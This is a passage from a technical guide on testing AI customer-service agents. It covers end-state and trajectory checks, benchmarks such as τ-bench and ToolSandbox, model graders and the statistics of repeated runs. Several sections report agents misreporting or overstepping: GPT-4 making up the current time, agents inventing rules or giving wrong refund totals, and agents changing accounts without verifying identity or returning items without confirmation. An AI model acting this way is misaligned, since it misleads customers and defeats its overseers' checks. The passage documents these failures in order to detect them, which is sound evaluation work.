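An agent can be consistent and wrong, so a developer also needs to test whether each run reached its goal. A test that requires every run to repeat the tool calls of one recorded good run would fail harmless variations, such as reading the policy before looking up order A173. The problem grows with the number of steps. If the agent also has to read the customer's saved notes before it pays, the three reads can come in six equally good orders, and the recording matches only one of them.

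Red Hat, a software company, suggests a looser comparison in *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026). The developer lists the tools each request should need, and a run passes if it calls that set of tools in any order. This accepts all six orders, but it also accepts a run that pays before reading the policy or calls the refund tool twice. A better test checks what the run changed and adds only the order constraints that matter.

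### What replaying a recorded run can show

A recorded run is still useful, but what it tests depends on which half of the agent loop the developer replays. The developer can replay the model's outputs while the real tools carry out the calls, as in the earlier test that always calls the refund tool twice. This tests the tools but not the model's choices. Red Hat gives the example of an updated agent that passes every test with canned model responses, then starts a web search whenever a customer types "Hello".

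The other option is to play back recorded tool results while the real model makes the choices. This shows whether a new model or prompt leads to the same decisions from the same information, but only until the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. The developer should log that run as having left the recording, not as a failure.

Developers can also test a new goal check by replaying whole saved runs, including some known to be bad, to see whether it passes and fails the right ones. This takes almost no compute because no model has to run. In practice, developers have to build much of this themselves. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find that testing frameworks give limited support for replay. They add that logging platforms record trajectories, but developers rarely turn what they observe in them into automated tests.

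### Changes that must have occurred

The first part of a goal check lists the changes that a successful run makes. For the kettle refund, these are one £40 payment to the card used for order A173, an order status of "refunded", and a closed case.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, scored customer-service agents in this way. In one of their tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one of these, so she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The score is

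r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, in which the only change is the return of the bottle to the right card. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can read any records it likes and word its messages freely.

This method requires each task to have exactly one correct end state. If the customer's instructions don't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different card in each run, and a good run will fail. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until they could find no such ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined every task that the agent rarely or never completed.

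Later benchmarks still compare databases but change how the customer takes part. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres and Dong (2025) gave the simulated customer tools so that both she and the agent can act on the same environment. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks still require the final database to strictly match the expected one and the agent to communicate the required information. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-TAU Bench, in which the agent builds an on-screen interface for the customer instead of asking her questions in a chat. Its full version has 1,000 tasks in ten domains, and it also requires an exact match of the final database.

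### Changes that must not have occurred

A check that looks only for the £40 payment would pass a run that also sent the customer a new kettle. AppWorld, a benchmark that Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, tests for this kind of side effect. It simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), which uses the benchmark, hand-written assertions check the final database in each of AppWorld's 750 tasks. A comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* says these assertions cover unintended changes.

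Requiring the database to match the expected state exactly catches every unwanted change, but it also fails runs over harmless ones. Checking separate assertions causes fewer of these failures, but it catches only the changes that somebody thought of. A developer can get most of the benefit of both by comparing the database before and after the run, removing the required and harmless changes from the list of differences, and failing the run if anything is left, including side effects that nobody foresaw.

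Some forbidden events leave no trace in the database. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) uses "minefields" to define events that must not happen at any point in a run. In one task, the agent has to work out a length of time but has no tool that gives the current time, so it should say that the task is impossible. GPT-4 made up the current time and used it to calculate an answer, which triggered the minefield and reduced its score to zero.

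Checking only for forbidden events is a poor test because an agent can avoid them by doing nothing. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 76.8 out of 100 on the ToolSandbox tasks that lacked a necessary tool, the best result of the 13 models, but 9.5 on tasks that needed several tool calls. Lu and colleagues attribute the high score to the model's failure to recognise when it should call a tool.

The developer also has to decide whether a failed attempt to do something forbidden counts as a violation. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) gives each run one score for completing the task and another for completing it validly, which requires that no forbidden change took effect. If the software rejects a forbidden request, the benchmark logs it but doesn't count it as a violation. Under this rule, a refund agent that asked to pay £80, was refused and then paid £40 would pass. That seems right for a test of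 outcomes, but the developer should still record the attempt, because the limit that stopped it may not exist everywhere.

ToolSandbox and AppWorld themselves remain in use. *ProST* is one example, and Abichandani and colleagues' experiments on reducing disagreement between runs used ToolSandbox.

### Order constraints that matter

Suppose the agent refunds the kettle without reading the policy. The kettle happens to qualify, so the database ends up correct. Only the trajectory shows that the agent issued the refund before it could have known that the kettle qualified.

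ToolSandbox handles order with "milestones", which are events that must happen during a run. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches for the right contact.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the correct details.
4. The message database contains the right text and number.

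The first two steps can happen in either order, the third must follow both, and the fourth must follow the third. Lu and colleagues represent these rules as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never lead back to where they started. The refund agent's graph needs only two arrows before payment, from the order lookup and the policy to the refund. With these arrows, a test can accept the two reads in either sequence without the developer having to list both.

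In τ-bench, as Yao and colleagues describe it, the final database has to match the expected result, but the agent can read records in any order. The benchmark therefore already tolerates much of the variation in routes, so Lu and colleagues seem too harsh when they criticise it for requiring a single predetermined sequence of actions.

A ToolSandbox score is the average of how well a run matches each milestone, or zero if the run hits a minefield. The average helps to diagnose failures because it shows how far the agent got, but a goal check should pass a run only if every condition holds. An agent that turns on the service, finds the right contact and then texts the wrong number has met two of the four milestones, so it gets half marks despite failing the task.

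The refund agent's constraint must also require that the results of the order lookup and the policy call both reach the model before it generates the refund call. Some models can make several tool calls at once, so an agent might request the order record and the refund in the same step. The log would list the lookup first, but the agent would have decided to pay without seeing its result. ToolSandbox penalises this by making calls that depend on each other always conflict when they are made in parallel. GPT-4 scored 69.2 on tasks with such dependencies, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6, a gap Lu and colleagues attribute to the larger models' parallel calls.

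### When are two end states equivalent?

Even two good runs of the kettle task leave slightly different databases. One payment might have the reference P-881 and a time of 14:02, and the other P-902 and 14:07. The refund reasons might be "cracked" and "arrived damaged". A goal check needs a rule for ignoring these differences.

Let N be a function that removes the fields the developer has decided to ignore and puts the rest into a standard form. Two end states E₁ and E₂ are equivalent for a task if

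N(E₁) = N(E₂)

In this example, N turns both payments into the same entry, which is 4,000 pence to the original card for order A173.

A field is safe to ignore if no person or later run would act differently because of it. The payment reference usually meets this test. A saved note such as "this customer reports damaged goods" doesn't, because it could change how the agent handles the customer's next claim. Whether the time of payment matters depends on the task. A five-minute difference doesn't matter on day 12 of a thirty-day window, but on the last night it could mean missing the deadline.

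Treating two states as equivalent because they are similar enough can lead to contradictions. If amounts within £1 of each other count as the same, then £39.50 matches £40.20 and £40.20 matches £40.90, but £39.50 doesn't match £40.90. Where a tolerance is necessary, the developer should compare every run with one fixed reference instead of comparing the runs with each other. ToolSandbox compares each run with a fixed milestone, column by column. A phone number has to match the milestone exactly, while the text of a message can match approximately. The benchmark combines the columns by multiplying their scores and taking a root, so a close match in the message text can't make up for a wrong phone number.

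Whether two runs reach equivalent end states is a separate question from whether those end states are acceptable. Two runs that both refuse a valid claim have equivalent end states, but both are wrong. If the customer writes only "please sort it out", a refund and a replacement might both be acceptable, but they leave the shop in different states. Huo and colleagues similarly note that one request can have several equally good answers. When several end states are acceptable, the goal check should list each one separately. It can then report how often the agent reaches each one, which a customer may care about even if the shop doesn't.

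The end state must also be final, so a test of the refund agent should wait until no payments or messages are pending before it examines the database. If a payment is still in a queue when the agent stops, the database may show no refund yet, or may later show two. ToolSandbox leaves out tools that start a background process, such as a timer, and interrupt the agent later, but a test of the refund agent can't leave out such delayed processes.

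### Free routes and imposed routes

The simplest way to get different routes is to let the agent run freely and group the runs by the order of their tool calls. This also shows how common each route is. However, a rare route can take hundreds of runs to appear even once, as with the rare splits in Fournier and colleagues' calculator.

The developer can instead impose a route, and there are at least three ways to do so.

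**Withdrawing a tool.** ToolSandbox withholds a necessary tool in 224 of its 1,032 scenarios to see whether the agent recognises that it can't finish. A developer who wants to impose a route instead withdraws tools only temporarily. For example, hiding every tool except the order lookup until the lookup returns a result will make the agent start there, unless it asks the customer a question first. The tool list is part of what the model reads, so these runs may also differ in other ways from runs in which the agent chooses its own route.

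A test can force the agent to take a different route by presetting the state of its tools. In ToolSandbox, the phone may start with cellular service off, so the agent has to turn it on before it can send a message. If low battery mode is also on, the agent has to turn that off first. For the refund agent, the developer can script the refund service to pay the refund and then lose its reply.

**Continuing from a recorded prefix.** The developer restores a recorded run to a chosen point and lets the agent continue from there, as *Divergent Paths* did for the last step of medical diagnoses. The developer must also restore the database to the same point as the conversation. Otherwise the agent might read in its history that a refund call timed out, when no such call reached this copy of the database. This method gives the most control, but the prefix may contain choices that the current agent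 would never make.

### Why success rates on self-chosen routes mislead

Suppose the developer groups 200 free runs by route and finds that the agent succeeds 88% of the time when it looks up the order first and 67% when it reads the policy first. These figures could arise even if the route made no difference, so they aren't enough to show that looking up the order first is better or that the agent should be instructed to do so.

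| Complaint | Order first | Policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 76 successes in 80 runs (95%) | 19 successes in 20 runs (95%) |
| Vague | 12 successes in 20 runs (60%) | 48 successes in 80 runs (60%) |
| All | 88 successes in 100 runs (88%) | 67 successes in 100 runs (67%) |

In this invented example, the agent tends to read the policy first when the complaint is vague, and vague complaints are harder to resolve. Within each kind of complaint, both routes succeed equally often. Forcing the agent to look up the order first would therefore not raise its success rate.

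The developer could compare the routes separately for clear and vague complaints, as the table does, but this accounts only for differences that somebody has noticed and recorded. Random assignment also accounts for the others. The developer picks a route at random for each complaint and makes the agent use it, so the agent can't choose one route for the hard cases. On average, each route then receives the same mix of complaints. In the example, both routes would succeed in about 78% of runs.

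The developer should analyse the runs by the route they were assigned, even if some agents departed from it. Removing those runs would bring the problem back, because the agent may be more likely to depart from its route in hard cases. It also helps to include a group with no imposed route. If the agent does worse under both imposed routes than it does when running freely, the restriction itself may be causing trouble. (How many runs the comparison needs is a statistical question.)

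### The test for the refund agent

The pseudocode below tests three routes. In two, the agent starts with a particular tool and can then use any of the four. The third reproduces a refund that times out after the payment has gone through and is then retried.

```
message = "The kettle in order A173 arrived cracked. I want my money back."
reply to any question = "It's the kettle, and I'd like a refund, please."
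```

ROUTES
  order_first:   offer only look_up until it returns, then all four tools
  policy_first:  offer only read_policy until it returns, then all four tools
  timeout_retry: play back look_up, read_policy, refund £40, refund £40
                 (the service pays on the first call, but its reply is lost)
                 then let the agent continue with all four tools

for each trial:
  route   = random choice from ROUTES
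  shop    = fresh copy of the test shop, with the clock set
  before  = snapshot(shop)
  run     = run_agent(message, shop, route)
  wait until no payment or message is pending
  changes = N(difference between before and snapshot(shop))

  A1: payments in changes == [£40 to the original card for A173]
  A2: A173 is "refunded" and the case is "closed"
  A3: changes contains nothing else
  A4: results of look_up and read_policy came before the first refund call
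  A5: the closing message tells the customer that £40 has been refunded

  record route and A1 to A5; the run passes only if all five hold
```

All three routes should reach the same end state, in which the customer has received £40 once, order A173 shows the refund, the case is closed, and nothing else in the shop has changed.

| Assertion | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| A1 | No payment, a double payment after the timeout, £4 instead of £40, or a refund on order A137 |
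| A2 | The money has gone out but the order still looks unpaid, so another agent may pay again |
| A3 | The agent also sends a new kettle, or escalates the case and locks the order |
| A4 | The agent pays before it can know whether the customer is eligible |
| A5 | The customer has her money, but the agent tells her that the refund failed |

On the timed-out route, the test replays the recorded calls through the real software and into a working copy of the refund service, so A1 tests whether the idempotency key prevents the second payment. A4 always holds on this route because the replayed calls include both reads, so its result is not evidence about the agent. Measuring how often the agent would retry by itself requires free runs with the same scripted timeout.

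With only one order and one message, random assignment protects mainly against conditions that change during the test, such as the load on the model's server. It matters more when the developer adds other orders and wordings.

An agent that read the policy but refunded every customer regardless could pass this test. The developer should therefore repeat the test with a kettle delivered 45 days ago, for which the correct end state contains no payment. The developer should also remove the idempotency key on purpose. If the timed-out route still passes A1, the test is faulty. Lu and colleagues checked their scenarios by having a second person play the agent, then running several models through them at least four times.

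Repeated runs also need a rule for combining their results. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish atomic oracles, which judge a single run, from aggregated oracles, which judge a set of runs of the same task. A strict requirement should pass only if no run violates it, while a softer one, such as politeness, might need only a majority. Red Hat's example requires the right choice of tools in 85% of runs, so seven correct runs out of eight would pass. That may be reasonable for choosing a search tool, but the same threshold on A1 would accept an agent that paid one in eight customers twice.

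### A correct end state can hide a broken procedure

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a τ-bench agent can break the shop's rules by returning an item without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks. Later studies suggest that such cases are common.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench four times per task and checked each successful run against six further conditions. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes, and answer their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one condition.

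| Model, retail tasks | Success on τ-bench's own score | Success with all six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

The extra conditions reverse the order of the last two models, so a developer choosing between them on the original score might pick the wrong one. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%.

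Only some of these failures involve a forbidden action. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 such cases in the airline tasks and found that actions that broke policy made up 24–35% of the errors, depending on the model. Most of the other errors were in what the agent told the customer, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund total. A constraint on the order of tool calls would miss these errors, but they still matter because a customer who hears of a rule that doesn't exist may give up a valid claim.

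Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report an even higher figure. They built AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the agent's runs against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on Tau2-Bench, 48 broke at least one rule. However, 449 of the 723 violations they counted for this model were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which rarely harms anyone. The seven times o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity are a much better reason to check procedure.

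The remedy is to check the trajectory as well as the end state, starting with the rules whose violation could do harm. Code can check many of these cheaply, as A4 does, but somebody has to write the rules. Lu and colleagues found that writing milestones took detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which they regard as an obstacle to expanding their benchmark. AgentPex saves much of that work. It extracted 104 rules for the airline tasks in the two main categories alone, and evaluating a run took about nine model calls and 139 seconds, and cost about $0.019. A thousand runs would cost about $19 and take more than a day and a half if evaluated one after another, but the tool can evaluate runs in parallel. Reading the results may be the larger burden, since Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop paying attention if the tool reports trivial and serious violations together.

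### A strict check can reject a good route

Cao and colleagues also found faults in τ-bench itself. Some task definitions leave out legitimate ways to help the customer. In those cases, the agent's actions could meet a written criterion but fail the database comparison simply because they changed the database. Cao and colleagues say there were only a few such cases, but they were looking at runs that had passed. Those wouldn't usually include good runs that the benchmark wrongly failed, so they probably saw only a small part of the problem.

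AgentPex shows how a check on the route can be too strict. In one airline task, a customer asks the agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings among her seven reservations. The agent cancelled the right two, but AgentPex lowered the agent's score partly because it didn't look up the reservations again afterwards. Looking them up again is a sensible precaution, but this step came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task. A company that wants its agents to check every cancellation should put this in their instructions, and a test shouldn't penalise an agent for skipping the check if the company doesn't require it.

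The simulated customer can also cause a good agent to fail. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the customer and told it only what the customer wanted, it made up information in 12.4% of conversations and disobeyed its instructions in 6.2%. Adding a list of what the customer knew and some example conversations reduced these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never got the chance to act, yet some of these runs counted as successes by accident. The refund test avoids most of these problems by fixing what the customer says, although its one scripted reply won't fit every question.

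For strict checks, the main remedy is for a person to read a sample of the failed runs and decide whether the agent or the check was at fault. If the agent reached another acceptable outcome, the developer adds it to the goal check. If the check required steps to happen in an order that wasn't necessary, the developer removes that constraint. This review takes staff time, particularly at first, and any change that allows a good run to pass may also allow a bad one. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping known bad runs and replaying them through the revised check.

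### A model used as a grader varies and errs

Code can compare payments, but it can't reliably judge the message in A5. τ-bench checks for required strings such as "54.04", and a similar check for "£40" would accept "I'm sorry, I can't refund your £40". Developers therefore often use a language model to judge the message.

Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the grader for their six conditions and checked its work. For two kinds of error, comparing the agent's actions with the list of expected ones confirmed 60 of 67 and 155 of 171 of the grader's findings. People checked 150 of its other findings and agreed with 134. Of the airline cases that Cao and colleagues reviewed in full, they judged 94–95% to be real violations. Some false alarms came from equivalent wordings, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable".

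These checks cover only violations that the grader reported, so they don't show how many it missed. GPT-5 also graded its own runs along with those of the other two models, and its own results were the best. That ranking may well be right, but a second grader from another company would have made it more convincing.

The high agreement may also not hold for an agent that rarely breaks the rules. Suppose 20 runs in 1,000 contain a violation, and a grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. It will report 18 real violations and 49 false ones, so only 27% of the reported violations will be real. Violations were common in Cao and colleagues' data, which makes a reported violation more likely to be real.

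Much less is known about how a grader's verdicts vary when it grades the same run twice. Sharma and colleagues graded each run once, with the grader's temperature at 1.0, and note that they didn't measure how the scores would change if the runs were graded again. People checked 13 of the violations the grader had flagged and found no false alarms, but with so small a sample, up to about 20% of all flagged violations could still be false alarms. The grader was also a poor substitute for checking the database, since its score for following the output rules flagged only 48% of the runs that had failed on Tau2-Bench. Dobslaw and colleagues describe model-based checks in general as unstable.

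A developer can limit grader errors by using code for every check that code can decide, which in the refund test means A1 to A4. For A5, the agent's software could require a structured field, such as "refund made: £40", and build the closing message from it. This removes the need for a grader but makes the message more rigid. If the shop wants the agent to write freely, the grader can judge each message three times and take the majority verdict. If its errors were independent, this would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8%. However, the same model is likely to misread the same sentence more than once, so the improvement will be smaller, and grading will still cost three times as much.

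The developer also needs a set of runs that people have graded, to test the grader before relying on it and again whenever its model or instructions change. The set should include runs that the grader passed, because the failures it missed can only be found among them. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating graders of agents, draws partly on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, for which people had already specified the correct final database. A shop has to specify the correct results under its own policies, and redo some of that work when the policies change.

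## How many runs are needed, and what counts as a pass?

A goal check gives each run a pass or a fail, but an agent that passes one run may fail the next. The developer therefore has to decide, ideally before seeing any results, how many times to run each task and what result is good enough for release. Huo and colleagues find that teams use judgement to set acceptable failure thresholds for each project. The developer can't get the threshold from statistics, but can use them to check whether there have been enough runs to tell if the agent meets it.

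### At least one success, or every success

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who asks a coding agent for five patches, since she can keep one that works and discard the rest. A shop can't discard a bad refund that its agent has issued, so it needs pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both from m runs of a task, of which c succeeded:

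pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is 0 if b is larger than a. The score for a set of tasks is the average over the tasks.

If the kettle task succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five runs contain only successes, so pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Every choice of five contains at least three successes, so pass@5 is 100%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky sample raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Here, that method gives 0.8⁵, or 33%.

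Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of R2E-Gym tasks on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so extra attempts add less than the average success rate suggests.

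*ORAgentBench* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in the Claude Code framework. In three attempts at each of 107 operations research problems, the agent solved 47 problems at least once but only 14 all three times.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose two versions of the refund agent both succeed in 95% of runs. Version A has a 95% chance of success on every task. Version B always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on the other half. Over eight runs of each task, pass^8 is

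Version A: 0.95⁸ = 66%

Version B: (1 + 0.9⁸) / 2 = 72%

Version B has the better pass^8, but all its failures are in one half of the tasks. If those tasks are the damaged-goods claims, the chance that eight such claims all go well is 43%. A developer who looks only at the 95% or pass^8 won't know which customers the failures affect.

Gains and losses on single tasks can also cancel out, as in the coding experiments. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate on-screen controls such as sliders, GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice and scored 52.5% both times. But 48 tasks (17.3%) had different results the second time, with 24 changing from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. The developer should therefore keep the results for each task, and set a separate requirement for any task where failure would have serious consequences.

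### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Seven correct runs out of eight would meet Red Hat's 85% requirement, but they say little about the underlying rate. Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval for a success rate p̂ observed in n runs:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If an agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate is 53% to 98%. Eight runs are therefore too few to distinguish an agent that almost always chooses the right tools from one that chooses the wrong tools almost half the time.

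*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts instead of two. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the lower end of the interval is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, and the agent passes. Running the agent 200 times costs far more than running it eight times, but a developer who stops at eight hasn't shown that the agent meets the requirement.

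Each test needs a stricter limit when it is part of a suite. If 50 tasks each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 92% chance of at least one. Bhardwaj uses the Holm correction, which sets a limit for each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. With 50 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/50 to raise an alarm, the next at most 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the suite at or below 5%, but makes a real fault in one task harder to detect.

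### How many runs to compare two versions

A developer who changes the prompt will want to know whether the score has changed by more than chance would explain. A sweep is one run of every task in the set, and σ is the standard deviation of the score across sweeps. If each version of the prompt gets n sweeps, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

The developer calls a difference real if it exceeds z_α/2 of these standard deviations, where z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate. For a true difference δ to pass that mark in 80% of experiments, it has to lie another z_β = 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. This gives

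δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) σ √(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

With σ at 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × 2.80² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8, so 9 sweeps per version. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples this to about 35.3, so 36 sweeps. Bjarnason and colleagues give the numbers for the smallest, median and largest σ that they observed:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
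|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest entries assume that the developer already knows σ, because nobody can estimate a spread from one sweep.

The paper calls each sweep of its 500 tasks a "run", so "9 runs" means 4,500 runs of the agent for each version. A smaller set of tasks has a larger σ. If the refund agent had 20 tasks with the same average variability, σ would be 1.5 × √(500/20), or 7.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would then take 221 sweeps, or 4,420 runs per version, almost as many as with 500 tasks. With nine sweeps of the 20 tasks, a developer could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

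On another coding benchmark, the noise also fell as the number of runs grew. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tested changes to a coding agent built on a small model, found a standard deviation of 2.1 points for a score based on 96 runs and about 1.0 for one based on 512.

The formula also assumes that the developer chose the two versions in advance. Picking the best of several versions and quoting its lead exaggerates the improvement, because the winner was probably lucky. Three times, the same researchers chose the best of several modified agents on one set of tasks and retested it on others. The winners' leads were 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points at first, and −0.35, −0.39 and 4.10 points on the new tasks. The researchers estimate that the best of five versions would lead by 2.4 points on average even if none of the five differed from the original. The developer should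 confirm the winner with fresh runs before relying on its score.

### Two routes, 48 of 50 and 41 of 50

The same reasoning applies to routes. Suppose the developer randomly assigns each run of the refund agent to either look up the order first or read the policy first, with 50 runs on each route.

| Imposed route | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order first | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86.5–98.9% |
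| Policy first | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69.2–90.2% |

The overlap between the intervals doesn't settle whether the routes differ, because two intervals can overlap even when a test of the difference is significant. Fisher's exact test compares the routes directly. If the route made no difference, chance would split the 11 failures in 100 runs at least as unevenly as 2 and 9 in 5.1% of experiments. The p-value is therefore 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

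An interval for the difference is more informative. The observed gap is 14 points, and Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 27 points. This interval excludes zero, but Fisher's test narrowly fails to reject the hypothesis of no difference because it is cautious in small samples, where its real false-alarm rate is below the stated 5%. A developer who tries both methods and reports the more convenient result loses the guarantee that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, so the developer should choose the method beforehand.

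Reading the policy first may well be worse, but the experiment was too small to establish this firmly, or to show that the routes are equally good. Fisher's test would need roughly 90 runs per route for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points.

### Showing that two routes are equivalent

To claim that the routes reach the goal equally often, the developer has to choose the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points. The routes are equivalent within this margin if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their success rates lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.) With 48 and 41 successes, the interval extends far beyond 5 points, so the developer has shown neither a difference (by Fisher's test) nor equivalence.

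Even if both routes had succeeded in 48 of their 50 runs, the interval would have extended more than 6 points on either side of zero, which is too wide to show equivalence within 5 points. If both routes truly succeed 95% of the time, the developer needs about 330 runs on each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin. A wider margin requires fewer runs, but the shop must be able to accept it, and the developer has to choose it before seeing the interval.

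*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* illustrates the gap between detecting no difference and showing equivalence. The researchers made four changes to how the agent's prompts were built and compared each version with the original on 231 tasks, with four runs per task, or 924 runs per version. They detected no difference for any change. The largest estimated effect was a drop of 2.1 points, from removing the model's earlier reasoning from its context. The 95% intervals extend at most 2.5 points either side of the estimates, so this drop is unlikely to exceed about 4.6 points. That would show equivalence within a 5-point margin, but not within 3 points. A wider interval, adjusted for the four comparisons, reaches a drop of 5.1 points, just outside the 5-point margin. Even equivalence within 5 points would be weak evidence about easier tasks, because every version failed 135 of the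 231 tasks on every run.

Bhardwaj's rule for comparing versions takes some account of this. A new version passes only if the test finds no significant drop and had enough runs to detect a drop of size δ, which limits the chance of passing a version that is δ worse. It fails if the drop is significant and the observed drop is at least δ. Bhardwaj claims that with that many runs, a version exactly δ worse will fail with the full planned probability, such as 90%. This can't be right, because chance makes the observed drop smaller than δ about half the time. Many of those versions will be marked "inconclusive" instead, so the developer should treat that verdict as a reason to hold the release.

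### Forbidden outcomes that never occurred

Suppose the developer makes 300 runs to check that the agent never pays a customer twice, and sees no double payment. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the runs therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, and a shop that makes 10,000 refunds a month could still be paying about 100 customers twice.

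In general, the upper limit p after n runs without a failure satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The same arithmetic applies when an agent never succeeds. *Contain, Conform, Compare* points out that an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time.

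The developer can learn more from 300 runs by forcing the dangerous condition to occur. In the earlier example, 5 refunds in 1,000 timed out after the payment had gone through. If all 300 test runs include such a timeout and none pays twice, the 1% limit applies only to timed-out refunds. Across all refunds, the limit for double payments from this cause is 0.5% × 1%, or 1 in 20,000. This limit depends on the timeout rate being right, and it doesn't cover double payments with other causes, such as two agents handling the same complaint. For an outcome this harmful, an idempotency key that makes the second payment impossible is more valuable than any practical number of runs.

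### How much variance lies between tasks

Results vary across a set of tasks both because some tasks are harder and because the agent doesn't always get the same result on the same task. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the tasks' success rates, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task. The ICC is 1 if some tasks always pass and the rest always fail, and 0 if all tasks have the same underlying success rate and their results differ only by chance.

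Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured variation between runs on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 validation questions at three levels of difficulty, and answering them may require web searches, calculations and several tools. FRAMES asks questions that draw on several documents, and they used 50 of its 824 questions, chosen at random. They ran each question 64 times and had another model, o4-mini, compare the answers with the correct ones. A run that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong.

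The table gives the paper's GAIA results for two models with web search. The "disagree" columns, derived from the paper's variances, show how often two runs of the same question have different results (2σ_w²).

| GAIA level | GPT-4o: accuracy | ICC | Disagree | GPT-5: accuracy | ICC | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
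| 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |

A higher ICC does not always mean that an agent's runs agree more often. Mustahsan and colleagues treat it as a sign of consistency and conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o at level 3, but two runs of GPT-5 disagreed about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's runs rarely disagreed because nearly all of them were wrong, and GPT-5's ICC was higher because its results differed more between questions. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate (77.3% against 63.5%), and its lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74) did correspond to more frequent disagreement between runs (18% against 13%).

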